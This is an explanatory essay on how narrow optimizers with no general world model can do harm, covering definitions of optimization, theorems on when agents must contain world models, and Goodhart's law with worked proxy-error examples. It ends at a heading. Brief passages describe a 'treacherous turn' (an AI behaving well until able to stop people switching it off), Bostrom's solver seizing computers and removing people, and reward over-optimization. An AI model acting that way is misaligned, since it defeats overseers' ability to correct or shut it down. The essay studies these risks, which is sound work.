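# Harm from narrow optimizers that have no general model of the world

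## What an optimizer without a world model is

A narrow optimizer is a system that is very effective at increasing one measure but has almost no information about the rest of the world. For example, a program that sells a large block of shares at a fixed fraction of market volume keeps selling regardless of the price. A social network's news feed first shows the posts that a user is most likely to click on or share. An evolving circuit is a design that software repeatedly copies with random changes and tests, keeping the copies that score best. Critics have blamed trading programs for market crashes and news feeds for political hatred, and both charges could be true even if the software doesn't understand what a market or a country is.

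### Basic terms

An optimizer is a process that searches for or steers towards outcomes that score high on some measure. Its objective is the measure it actually raises. Designers often care about something hard to measure, such as whether readers are well informed, but have the system raise something easier to measure, such as clicks. An objective that stands in for the real aim is called a proxy.

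The words "or steers towards" make this broader than a well-known definition in AI safety research. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They exclude a bottle cap, for example, because it reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. That restriction suits a paper about whether training might produce a neural network that runs a search with an objective of its own. It is too narrow for a study of harm, since a trading rule that runs no search while it trades can move a price as far as one that does.

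A broad definition has the opposite problem. It may include everything, because someone can always say that whatever a system did was what it was optimizing for. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) proposes a test, which is to disturb the system and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections passes, because it will reach 1.414 even if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after being nudged out of the old one. The bottle cap also fails, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A ball rolling into a valley passes weakly, which Flint accepts because he treats optimization as a matter of degree.

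"World model" is a more contested term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that the field has no consensus on what one is, and defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, which fits chess or share prices badly. There is more agreement about what a world model does. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), its core function is to predict the state that results from an action taken in the current state. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before taking them. From here on, "world model" means information inside a system that predicts what will follow from the system's possible actions. A world model is general if it applies well beyond one task.

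A policy is a rule that goes straight from a situation to an action. Unlike a world model, it can be excellent without predicting anything. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classifies the systems that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements as mainly policy models.

A narrow optimizer is a system that is strongly tuned to one objective and has no general world model. Its opposite is a general reasoner, such as a leading language-model agent of 2026, which can predict and plan across many domains.

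### Solving a problem and acting on the surroundings

Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, points out that the word covers two abilities that can occur apart. A linear-program solver finds the best value of a simple formula within a set of limits, for instance the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional minimums. It solves a problem on paper, and nothing in it pushes the world anywhere. A simple reinforcement learner keeps a table of how well each action has paid off in each situation and picks the best entry. It runs no optimization algorithm inside, on Skalse's account, yet over time it steadily pushes its environment in one direction. (This is model-free learning: the system learns which actions paid off without learning to predict how the environment works.)

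Skalse quotes and disputes a passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that only searches for solutions to problems. Bostrom argues that if the search is sophisticated enough, it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt. Skalse objects that Bostrom never explains how a strong solver would become something that acts on the world.

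Several readers replied that the distinction is not sharp, because a solver is also a physical machine that draws current, gives off heat and changes the matter it is made of. One commenter concluded that every solver is already an optimizer of its surroundings, held back by guardrails that might fail. Skalse answered by comparing two computers, one that solves linear programs very fast and another that solves them but also tries to stop people from turning it off. These are plainly different machines, and the first may even be the better solver.

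A further exchange under the post seems to me to locate the leak more exactly than either side did.

Whether a solver optimizes anything outside the computer depends on where its feedback comes from. If the score depends only on states inside the computer, the solver optimizes only those states, and waste heat is a side effect. But suppose the machine searches for the program that returns an answer soonest, as measured by a real clock. A program that reached the internet through stray radio signals and bought more hardware would then score well, and a strong enough search could settle on it. The same commenter proposed scoring programs by a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that nothing outside the computer can affect the score. The distinction therefore holds for a solver scored this way and weakens when the score comes from a physical measurement, as it does for some evolved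 circuits.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimizers by whether they can try options before committing to one. A selection process builds a candidate, gets a score for it, and tries another; only the final choice has consequences. A control process gets one run, in which every action has consequences and changes which actions are available next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and moves its fins but can never go back to try a different path.

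Demski thinks people misjudge algorithms when they confuse selection with control. A method that performs terribly for a million rounds before it finds something good works well as a selector but badly as a controller. The distinction also matters for harm, because a selector working in a simulation can discard bad candidates without hurting anyone, while a controller's mistakes all affect the real world. Product testing on a live website mixes the two. The company is selecting among versions of its software, but real people have already used each version it rejects.

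One can also contain the other. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. Effective controllers are themselves usually products of a selection process.

### Searching the map and searching the territory

John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes searching through actual objects from searching through a representation of them. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want to find the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference rock. We can search the territory by comparing each rock with the reference on a balance, discarding it if it is too heavy, and otherwise keeping it if it is heavier than the best so far. Or we can search a map by weighing all the rocks, including the reference, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, and running the same algorithm there.

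The map takes more work to make, and the method can fail if the scale drifts or someone picks up the wrong rock at the end. But the map can also be used for tasks that nobody had in mind when they made it, such as finding the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth's short answer to why map-searchers seem more powerful is that "maps generalize". The balance method needs only a working balance, which explains much of why narrow optimizers are so common. When trials take little effort and the task stays the same, making a map adds work for little benefit.

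Readers objected that the difference is one of degree, and that what goes into the map already limits what the map can be used for. For example, a spreadsheet of rocks' weights is useless for finding the most beautiful rock.

### Outer selection

Much of what looks like cleverness in a narrow optimizer comes from outer selection, which is training, evolution or repeated product testing that keeps whatever scored well, without the system itself foreseeing anything. In *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas (2026) contrasts bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but the hacker predicted what would work, while the resistant bacteria are descended from ones that happened to survive.

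Douglas lists the mistakes that follow from mistaking a system shaped by selection for one that predicts. Observers expect it to cope with new conditions, although selected behaviour often fails outside the conditions that shaped it. They read intention into its results. They also underrate how well tuned it is, because the computation that tuned it happened earlier and elsewhere.

For the purpose of explaining harm, ordinary neural-network training can be counted as an optimizer without a world model, because the missing foresight is what matters. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the score. One commenter objected that this involves no pool of candidates and no culling. Another replied that gradient descent and natural selection both move locally through a huge space of designs with little or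 no foresight. The two processes may well produce different behaviour in other respects.

### What "tightly optimized" means

A tightly optimized system combines strong search, a fixed objective and little slack. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives a way to express the strength of a search. Rank all possible outcomes by the objective, and count the share that are at least as good as the one achieved:

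strength in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits, of optimization power. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and it depends on what one assumes would have happened without the optimizer. The measure is still useful for distinguishing an optimizer's strength from its other good qualities.

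Accuracy is one of these. A weather model can be extremely accurate without steering anything, while a news feed can be wrong about individual users much of the time and still collect far more clicks than a random ordering would. Speed is another. The formula has no term for time or for the number of attempts, an omission that some of Yudkowsky's readers criticized. Natural selection is very slow but has hit some very small targets, such as eyes. Speed still matters to harm because a faster optimizer leaves people less time to step in.

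A fixed objective is one that the system does not revise when circumstances change. Slack is spare capacity, such as the empty minutes in a timetable that keep one late train from delaying others. According to *Persistence in Complex Systems* (2022), engineers optimize a model of a system and seldom know in detail how that model differs from the real system, so a design that is optimal in the classical sense can be very sensitive to small changes that are likely to occur in practice.

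### Borderline systems

| System | How it optimizes | What it can predict | Narrow optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Controls a room's temperature by switching the heating | Nothing | Barely: it has no world model, but its tuning is very weak |
| Guided missile | Controls its own flight, probably by formula | Where its target is heading | Yes |
| Chess engine | Controls a game by searching through moves | The legal consequences of any move | Yes |
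| Linear-program solver | Solves a problem that a user has written down | Nothing beyond what the user wrote | Yes, but it acts only through whoever uses the answer |
| Natural selection | Selects among living organisms | Nothing | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Plans and acts in many domains | A great deal, unevenly | No |

The missile shows that having a world model and running a search are separate matters. Demski, who says he is unsure how real missiles work, supposes that they track the target with a simple model and then steer by explicit formulae. If so, a missile has a simple world model but runs no search, and it would not be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

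Natural selection is a narrow process with no foresight, but it produced human beings, who have a lot of it. A language-model agent can likewise be more general than the process that optimizes it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) uses "optimiser" for an outer loop that searches through prompts, tools and model settings for the configuration that scores best on a given metric. Such a loop can be narrow even when the agent inside it is a general reasoner, so a conclusion about the agent may not apply to the loop.

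The chess engine is the most instructive case because its model of chess is perfect. The rules are complete, so the engine can work out exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves. Someone playing against Stockfish, a leading engine, can predict the result much more easily than any single move, which is a sign that the engine steers very strongly towards winning. But its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent that its opponent is a child or that someone is reaching for the plug.

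At the other extreme, even the simple learner with its table of payoffs has a minimal world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* allows a model to contain only rewards and values, and a table of expected payoffs predicts something about the result of each action. A news feed that estimates clicks predicts somewhat more, but only about the user's next few seconds. "No general world model" therefore covers a range of systems, and there are theorems about how much of a world model a successful system must have. For judging harm, a more practical test is whether the system can predict the damage. A feed may predict clicks very well without modeling how a year of them affects the user.

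### The question

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A narrow optimizer can optimize efficiently, but it lacks the ability to work across domains. Many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on that ability. In them, a system works out that people might switch it off, and it behaves well until it is strong enough to stop them. This is called a treacherous turn. Demski suggests that a powerful controller with no internal search might still go badly wrong without planning to.

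That leaves two questions. The first is whether systems that foresee almost nothing can do large harm, and if so, how. The second is whether the remedies researchers have designed for general reasoners, such as giving a model written principles or reading its reasoning for signs of bad intent, help with a system that cannot use principles and produces no reasoning to read.

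## When an optimizer can succeed without a world model

A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without predicting anything, but its task is easy. Cyberneticians and roboticists argued for decades over whether a system could excel at a hard task while containing no information about where its actions lead. Several theorems since 2025 partly answer this question. They show that a system that can reach many different goals over many steps must contain a world model, while one that looks only a single step ahead need not.

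### Regulators and robots

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that control always requires a model. A regulator, such as an airport's control tower, takes actions that combine with outside events, such as the positions of aircraft, to produce an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if its outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how scattered they are, so a regulator that gets the same outcome every time does perfectly.

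According to their theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given event with the same action. If a regulator responds to the same event with different actions that lead to different outcomes, choosing the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less scattered, so that regulator is not among the most successful. In the most successful regulators, all the actions used for the same event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can remove all but one of them without making the regulator less successful.

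Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each event, a model of the system. Their abstract also calls the regulator isomorphic with the system, which usually means that the two match part for part. The theorem does not establish this, because the rule may assign the same action to many events. They also concede that some regulators that are not models are just as successful, though "unnecessarily complex".

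Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), citing John Wentworth, object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may even assign the same action to every event. For example, a blind that stays down keeps a darkroom dark in any weather, so it regulates the light perfectly, and its one position counts as a model of the sky under the 1970 definition.

The same paper makes a distinction that is more useful for thinking about harm, between reacting to a disturbance and reacting to the error it causes. When cold air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin trigger extra heat before its blood has cooled. A cow that could sense only its blood temperature would have to cool down a little first. Conant and Ashby conclude that regulation by error alone can never remove all the variation. A system that can only react to its mistakes has to make some first, which matters a great deal if a single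 mistake can do serious harm.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a table again does not need a stored description of it, which might be out of date. On this view, intelligent behaviour can come from loops of sensing and acting, with no explicit representation in between. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often took him to oppose representation of any kind. He described traditional AI as expecting something much more demanding, an objective model with a matching entry for each object in the world.

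Part of this dispute is about what the word "model" covers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model. A policy trained without an explicit model may still depend on the information such a model would contain. Progress requires a way to check whether the policy has that information, in whatever form.

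### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues devised such a check. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an estimate of those transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

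The agent accepts goals from a large family. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state on the next step, or to reach it eventually. Harder goals require the agent to meet several of these sub-goals in order, or let it choose between two or more such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, written n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

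The agent may fall short of the best possible agent, but on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best achievable chance is 80%, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Such an agent's choices can reveal what its actions do. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff lever opens a door. We tell the agent to press a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 50 times. If it presses red, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses blue, only if the door opens more than k times. We repeat this for every k from 0 to 50. Blue is usually the better bet when k is low, and red is certain to win when k is 50. A competent agent switches from blue to red near the median number of openings. If it switches at 25, the door opens about half the time.

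Nobody has to wait for the lever to move, because the method uses only the choice of button. An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late, but only where the two bets are close enough for the mistake to be cheap. That limits the error, as Theorem 1 of the paper makes precise. If P is the true probability of the transition, the recovered estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

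Each pull of the lever uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so 50 pulls make a goal of depth 101.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could reveals the probability to within 0.10. The bound is loose for very good agents. A perfect agent switches at the median, which is never more than one opening away from the average, so 50 pulls are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.02. As long as δ is below 1, a deep enough goal makes the estimate as accurate as one likes.

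The last row is the most relevant to harm. When an event happens once in a thousand tries, the possible error is more than four times the event's probability, so the recovered estimate could easily be zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon or some tolerance for failure need not learn such rare transitions. A system could therefore be competent at long and varied tasks and still contain no information about a rare disaster.

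They conclude that, with that exception, any method that trains a general agent to this standard also trains a world model into it. They add that the theorem proves only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

They also tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still worked, and its average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem.

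This evidence is weaker than it may look, because these agents had an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that a system trained without a model would acquire one. Richens and colleagues support that claim with their proof and with other researchers' evidence that some model-free networks learn implicit models and may even plan.

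### Acting one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero. This could mean that short-sighted agents need no model, or that the method fails to find the one they have. A second theorem decides between these explanations for an optimal myopic agent, one that is perfect at every goal that has to come true immediately after its next action. Nobody can infer anything about the probability of any transition from such an agent's choices, so every value from 0 to 1 remains possible.

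The proof relies on a hypothetical world in which all actions have the same effects. No choice is better than any other, so every possible set of choices is optimal. An observer who knows only the agent's choices cannot rule out that the agent is in such a world, where the probabilities could be anything.

A world in which actions make no difference is an odd one to rest a proof on. In a world where they do make a difference, the choices of an optimal myopic agent must still pick out the best action for each goal. A news feed that shows the post with the best chance of a click has to get that comparison right, but it works equally well whether the chances are 2% and 3% or 20% and 30%. Knowing which post is best is much less than having a world model. So there is room for highly skilled systems with no world model, provided that they look only one step ahead. (Some alignment researchers would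 like to make systems myopic on purpose, as a safety measure.)

The myopic agent in this theorem can accept any number of one-step goals, so handling a variety of goals does not by itself require a system to contain a world model.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, sees the whole state of the world, and does reasonably well at every goal. Few real systems meet all of these conditions, and two papers from 2026 relax them.

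*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The result then holds only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the red and blue buttons achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the lever with P = 0.5 and 50 pulls, the bound for a perfect agent rises from 0.07 to about 0.11.

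Fewer goals are also enough. The full family of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, although the original proof used only a small part of it. Cifuentes needs only choices between two sequences, such as "the door opens on each of the next three pulls" and "the door stays shut on each of the next ten". Comparing runs of successes with runs of failures is sufficient to estimate the probability of success. For agents that do not randomize, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound in Theorem 1.

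Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds if the agent cannot tell which state it is in, even if all states look identical. This is because the goals have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has happened to pull the lever 50 times. It only needs to know how often the lever works, so that it can choose which button to press. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

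The result also depends on defining goals by the real state of the world. If goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, an agent can be optimal without any information about the transitions between states. Narrow optimizers are often closer to this case. A feed's objective may be the number of clicks in a log, which is an observation, and the log doesn't record how the readers are doing.

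In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to perform well on average instead of tolerably at every goal. The argument starts from how much an agent loses by betting wrong. Suppose one button would win 75% of the time and the other 25%. Whenever the agent presses the worse button, its chance of winning is two-thirds lower than the best possible. If its average loss relative to the best possible result is 2%, it can press the worse button only 3% of the time, so its choices reliably indicate which outcome is likelier.

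An agent's choices on bets near 50–50 reveal almost nothing about its world model, because a wrong choice barely affects its performance. When some of the world is hidden, the test must therefore include enough lopsided bets, and they must not all favor the same answer, or an agent that always gives that answer would do well, as the darkroom blind did. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect set of answers to such even-odds bets may not reveal the probabilities. To recover them, an investigator has to offer the agent a choice between each bet and a series of lotteries with known odds, and see where its preference changes.

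An agent may also need memory, because two different histories can look the same at the present moment and still require opposite bets. An agent whose memory does not separate them must lose on at least one, so an agent with a low average loss must remember the difference. But Nayebi derives this only for distinctions that change a confident bet in the test, and good performance does not require the agent to remember anything else.

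### One goal over a long horizon

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs a world model to achieve many goals over many steps, but not to achieve goals one step away. Neither theorem covers a trading program built to maximize profit over a year, because it has a single goal and a long horizon.

A long horizon does not by itself require a world model. In an example from Cifuentes, an agent stands in one of five positions in a row and can try to move left or right. Each direction has an unknown probability of working, and when a move fails the agent stays where it is. If the goal is to reach the middle eventually, always moving towards it is certain to succeed as long as moves in each direction sometimes work. The probabilities then can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

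A harder goal reveals slightly more. Suppose that a move outwards from either end leads straight back to the middle, and that the agent must reach an end and then return to the middle on its very next move. The best plan is to keep going in whichever direction is more reliable. An optimal agent's choice therefore shows which direction is more reliable, but not how reliable either one is. Recovering a whole model takes far more testing. By Nayebi's formula, the random world with 20 states and 5 actions would need on the order of 100,000 test goals, with 50 attempts each.

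Learners that pursue one objective without a model are common. For example, some experimental pricing programs use Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps a table of long-run payoffs.

Still, a single goal can involve many decisions. Chess has one objective, but each of its enormous number of positions poses a different choice between moves. A sufficiently varied world might similarly require as much prediction as a long list of goals. Richens and colleagues expect that tasks outside the family they study would also require a model, but they do not prove this for one objective in a varied world.

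These theorems show only that some kinds of success do not require a world model, so they do not imply that narrow systems lack one. Training may give a system a model that its task does not require. Poor performance does not prove that a system lacks a model either, since an agent can have a good model and plan badly with it.

It does seem justified to conclude, more narrowly, that a fixed objective forces a system to predict only things that affect its score. The objective would not push the trading program to predict other people's losses unless those losses eventually reduced its own profit. A longer horizon makes that more likely, because a program that trades all year does worse if it ruins the market in March. But even a system that is close to perfect at its job can miss harm that never affects its score. The theorems also assume that the rules of the world stay fixed, which is doubtful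 for markets and audiences because both react to the software.

Finding out what a particular narrow system can predict is harder than the lever example suggests. The method involves giving an agent many different goals, but a program with one built-in objective can't be given others. An investigator would have to look inside the program, usually with a probe, which is a small model trained to read some feature of the world from a network's internal activity. As Richens and colleagues point out, probes can find knowledge that never shows up in a system's choices. But the investigator usually has to choose which feature the probe is trained to read, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe.

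## Why optimizing a measure can defeat its purpose

Goodhart's law helps explain why a system that is excellent at its job can still do harm, including harm it cannot predict. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it is optimized. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

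### Four variants

The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top scorers include many whose scores are too high by chance | A basketball team drafts players by height alone | Search only |
| Extremal | The search reaches extreme cases, where the measure and the goal are related differently | A rule linking height to wind speed, learned near the ground, fails high in the atmosphere | Search only |
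| Causal | Someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal | A teacher changes pupils' grades, and they learn nothing more | An action, but no opponent |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | An opponent |

(The cobra story is set in colonial India and may be a legend.)

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which calls the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is luck and discount it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes suddenly, outside the range anyone has observed.

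Only the adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. That party could be a capable AI system, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this as unlikely in its experiments, because the language models of the time were too weak to manipulate their own scoring. With a narrow optimizer, the opponent is usually a person, such as a spammer who has worked out what a search engine ranks highly. The other three variants need no opponent, so they are the ones that can make a simple search harmful.

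### Choosing the best of N

The regressional variant has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each option's score is

proxy = true value + error

and that an optimizer looks at N options and takes the one with the highest proxy. Let the true values and the errors be independent of each other, and let both follow a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

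With N = 1,000, the search applies about 10 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average. The proxy is the sum of two independent standard normal quantities, true value and error, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winner's proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because true value and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning score on average, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

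The chosen option is worth 2.3, half its score. That is still far better than the 0 that a random choice would give, and the best option available is worth only 3.24 on average. Searching more options would give an even better result.

This depends on the errors being light-tailed, which means that very large ones are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors are different. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One error in a thousand is then larger than 10, and one in a million is larger than 100. These errors are actually a little less variable overall than the normal ones, with a standard deviation of 0.87. But the results of a wide search are very different:

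| Options searched (N) | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The two kinds of error are equally harmless when there are ten options to choose from, but when there are a million and the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring option has a proxy score of about 135 and is worth hardly more than one picked at random.

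An option can get a very high score in two ways. It can have both a high true value and a large error, or an ordinary true value and an enormous error. If errors are normally distributed, the first is much more likely, because enormous errors almost never happen. If errors are heavy-tailed, the second is more likely, so a wide enough search finds the option with the largest error, and that option's true value is left to chance.

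*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about an optimizer that accepts any option scoring above some threshold. Suppose the error in the score is heavy-tailed, independent of the true value, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true value. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of an accepted option falls back to the average across all options. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

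"Catastrophic" is a strong name for the first result, since the optimizer does no worse than random choice would. The search is wasted, but it doesn't select for bad options.

For that to happen, the errors have to be related to the true values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, so the proxy looks equally trustworthy for good and bad options. Yet as the search becomes more selective, the expected true value of the winner falls without limit. An investor who ranks funds by reported profit could have a similar problem if the funds that overstate their profits the most are frauds.

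They also simulate how such errors might arise. A designer chooses among 100,000 simple recommendation programs by testing them on a simulated user, but the test underestimates how quickly the user becomes attached to whatever the program shows. Although the test score and the user's real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across all the programs, the program with the highest test score gives a satisfaction of 986, while the most satisfying one gives 56,539.

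El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for satisfaction makes a dramatic result more likely because a recommendation that exactly matches the user's taste earns up to 100,000 points, while a slightly worse match earns far fewer. Still, the simulation does show that the top-ranked choice can be terrible even when the overall correlation is respectable.

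To see whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But other researchers had found that optimizing against reward models eventually makes the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true quality are not independent. In one of their examples, light-tailed errors cluster around mediocre options, and strong optimization still achieves nothing. Light-tailed errors alone therefore do not make a proxy safe, so *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that does not assume independence.

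### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that perfectly measures some of the things people care about and omits the rest.

In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Space and attention are limited, so the example assumes that the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

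Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The optimizer raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally to make room. The total rises at first, because revenue and engagement quality were badly neglected, and reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective, which is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, has risen only from 2 to 10 and can go higher. The optimizer continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

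Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if such an optimizer converges, every quantity its objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. This happens to diversity even though the objective doesn't penalize it. As long as any diversity remains, the optimizer can give some up for a little more revenue, and the objective doesn't count the loss.

The second result is that the loss can be as large as one likes. It depends on several assumptions:

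- People always prefer more of each quantity, and all the quantities compete for the same limited resources.
- Moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each quantity matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it there already is.
- At least one omitted quantity can fall low enough to outweigh any gain elsewhere.
- The optimizer continues until its objective is as high as possible, or rises without limit.

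The third and fourth assumptions are the most doubtful in practice. In the worked example the floor was zero, so the damage was limited. Real optimizers also stop long before they maximize their objective, because they run out of time, data or money, or because someone changes the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for people to replace the objective as conditions change. If the objective always contains whatever people currently care about most, and the optimizer wastes nothing, then small steps are guaranteed to help. But the optimizer must move slowly enough for people to react, which is a hard condition to meet for software that acts thousands of times a second. The other remedy is to hold every omitted quantity constant, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of what was omitted.

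None of these results requires the optimizer to understand what it is doing. Picking the largest of a thousand numbers takes no world model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimizer as a black box that raises its objective by any method. A clever planner and a blind search do the same damage if they reach the same maximum, although the planner may get there sooner or find options the blind search would miss.

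### When optimizing a proxy helps

The same mathematics also explains why most optimizers are useful. Either light-tailed, independent errors or a weak search can be enough to make optimizing an imperfect proxy beneficial. Every entry in the table of winners is above zero, even with heavy-tailed errors. The recommender in the example helped at first, and it would have done only good if someone had stopped it at 20. Spam filters and route planners also optimize imperfect proxies, and people are better off for it.

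Designers can also check whether optimizing a proxy is achieving its purpose. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants, suggests optimizing one proxy and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the true value of the result. Machine-learning engineers do this when they hold back some of their data for testing. The second proxy becomes unreliable if they start using it to choose between systems.

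Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers cannot follow the advice to optimize a proxy only until it stops helping, because nobody can locate that point in advance. The point depends on the tails of the error's distribution, where the error is the difference between the proxy and the true goal. Designers need a proxy because they cannot write down the true goal, so they cannot know the distribution of the error either.

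El-Mhamdi and Hoang support this by comparing two cases with the same ratio of error to true value and the same heavy tail in the errors. In both, the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with the goal. When the true value has an upper limit, selection becomes counterproductive once it is narrower than roughly the best one in 256. When the true value has a moderately heavy tail of its own, this happens only at about the best one in 4 million. A designer who knew the correlation but not the tails could misjudge the safe degree of selection by a factor of about 16,000.

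Maier and colleagues go further and argue that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this claim is less secure. The theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and stronger optimization keeps helping if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. They expect it to become harmful in general-purpose systems because an error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. That is a reasonable guess, but it applies less clearly to a program with one small job.

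They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early. But if the point of reversal is unknown, so is the right place to stop. A cautious limit may give up most of the benefit, and a generous one may be too late. (Other proposals limit the search in a different way, for example by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best.)

Even if the true goal can't be measured in advance, someone may be able to measure it afterwards. If they can do so for even a small sample, they can see that the proxy has failed and correct it. The argument that optimizing a measure can defeat its purpose is therefore strongest where the damage is quick or irreversible, or where nobody is checking.

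### A proxy for illness

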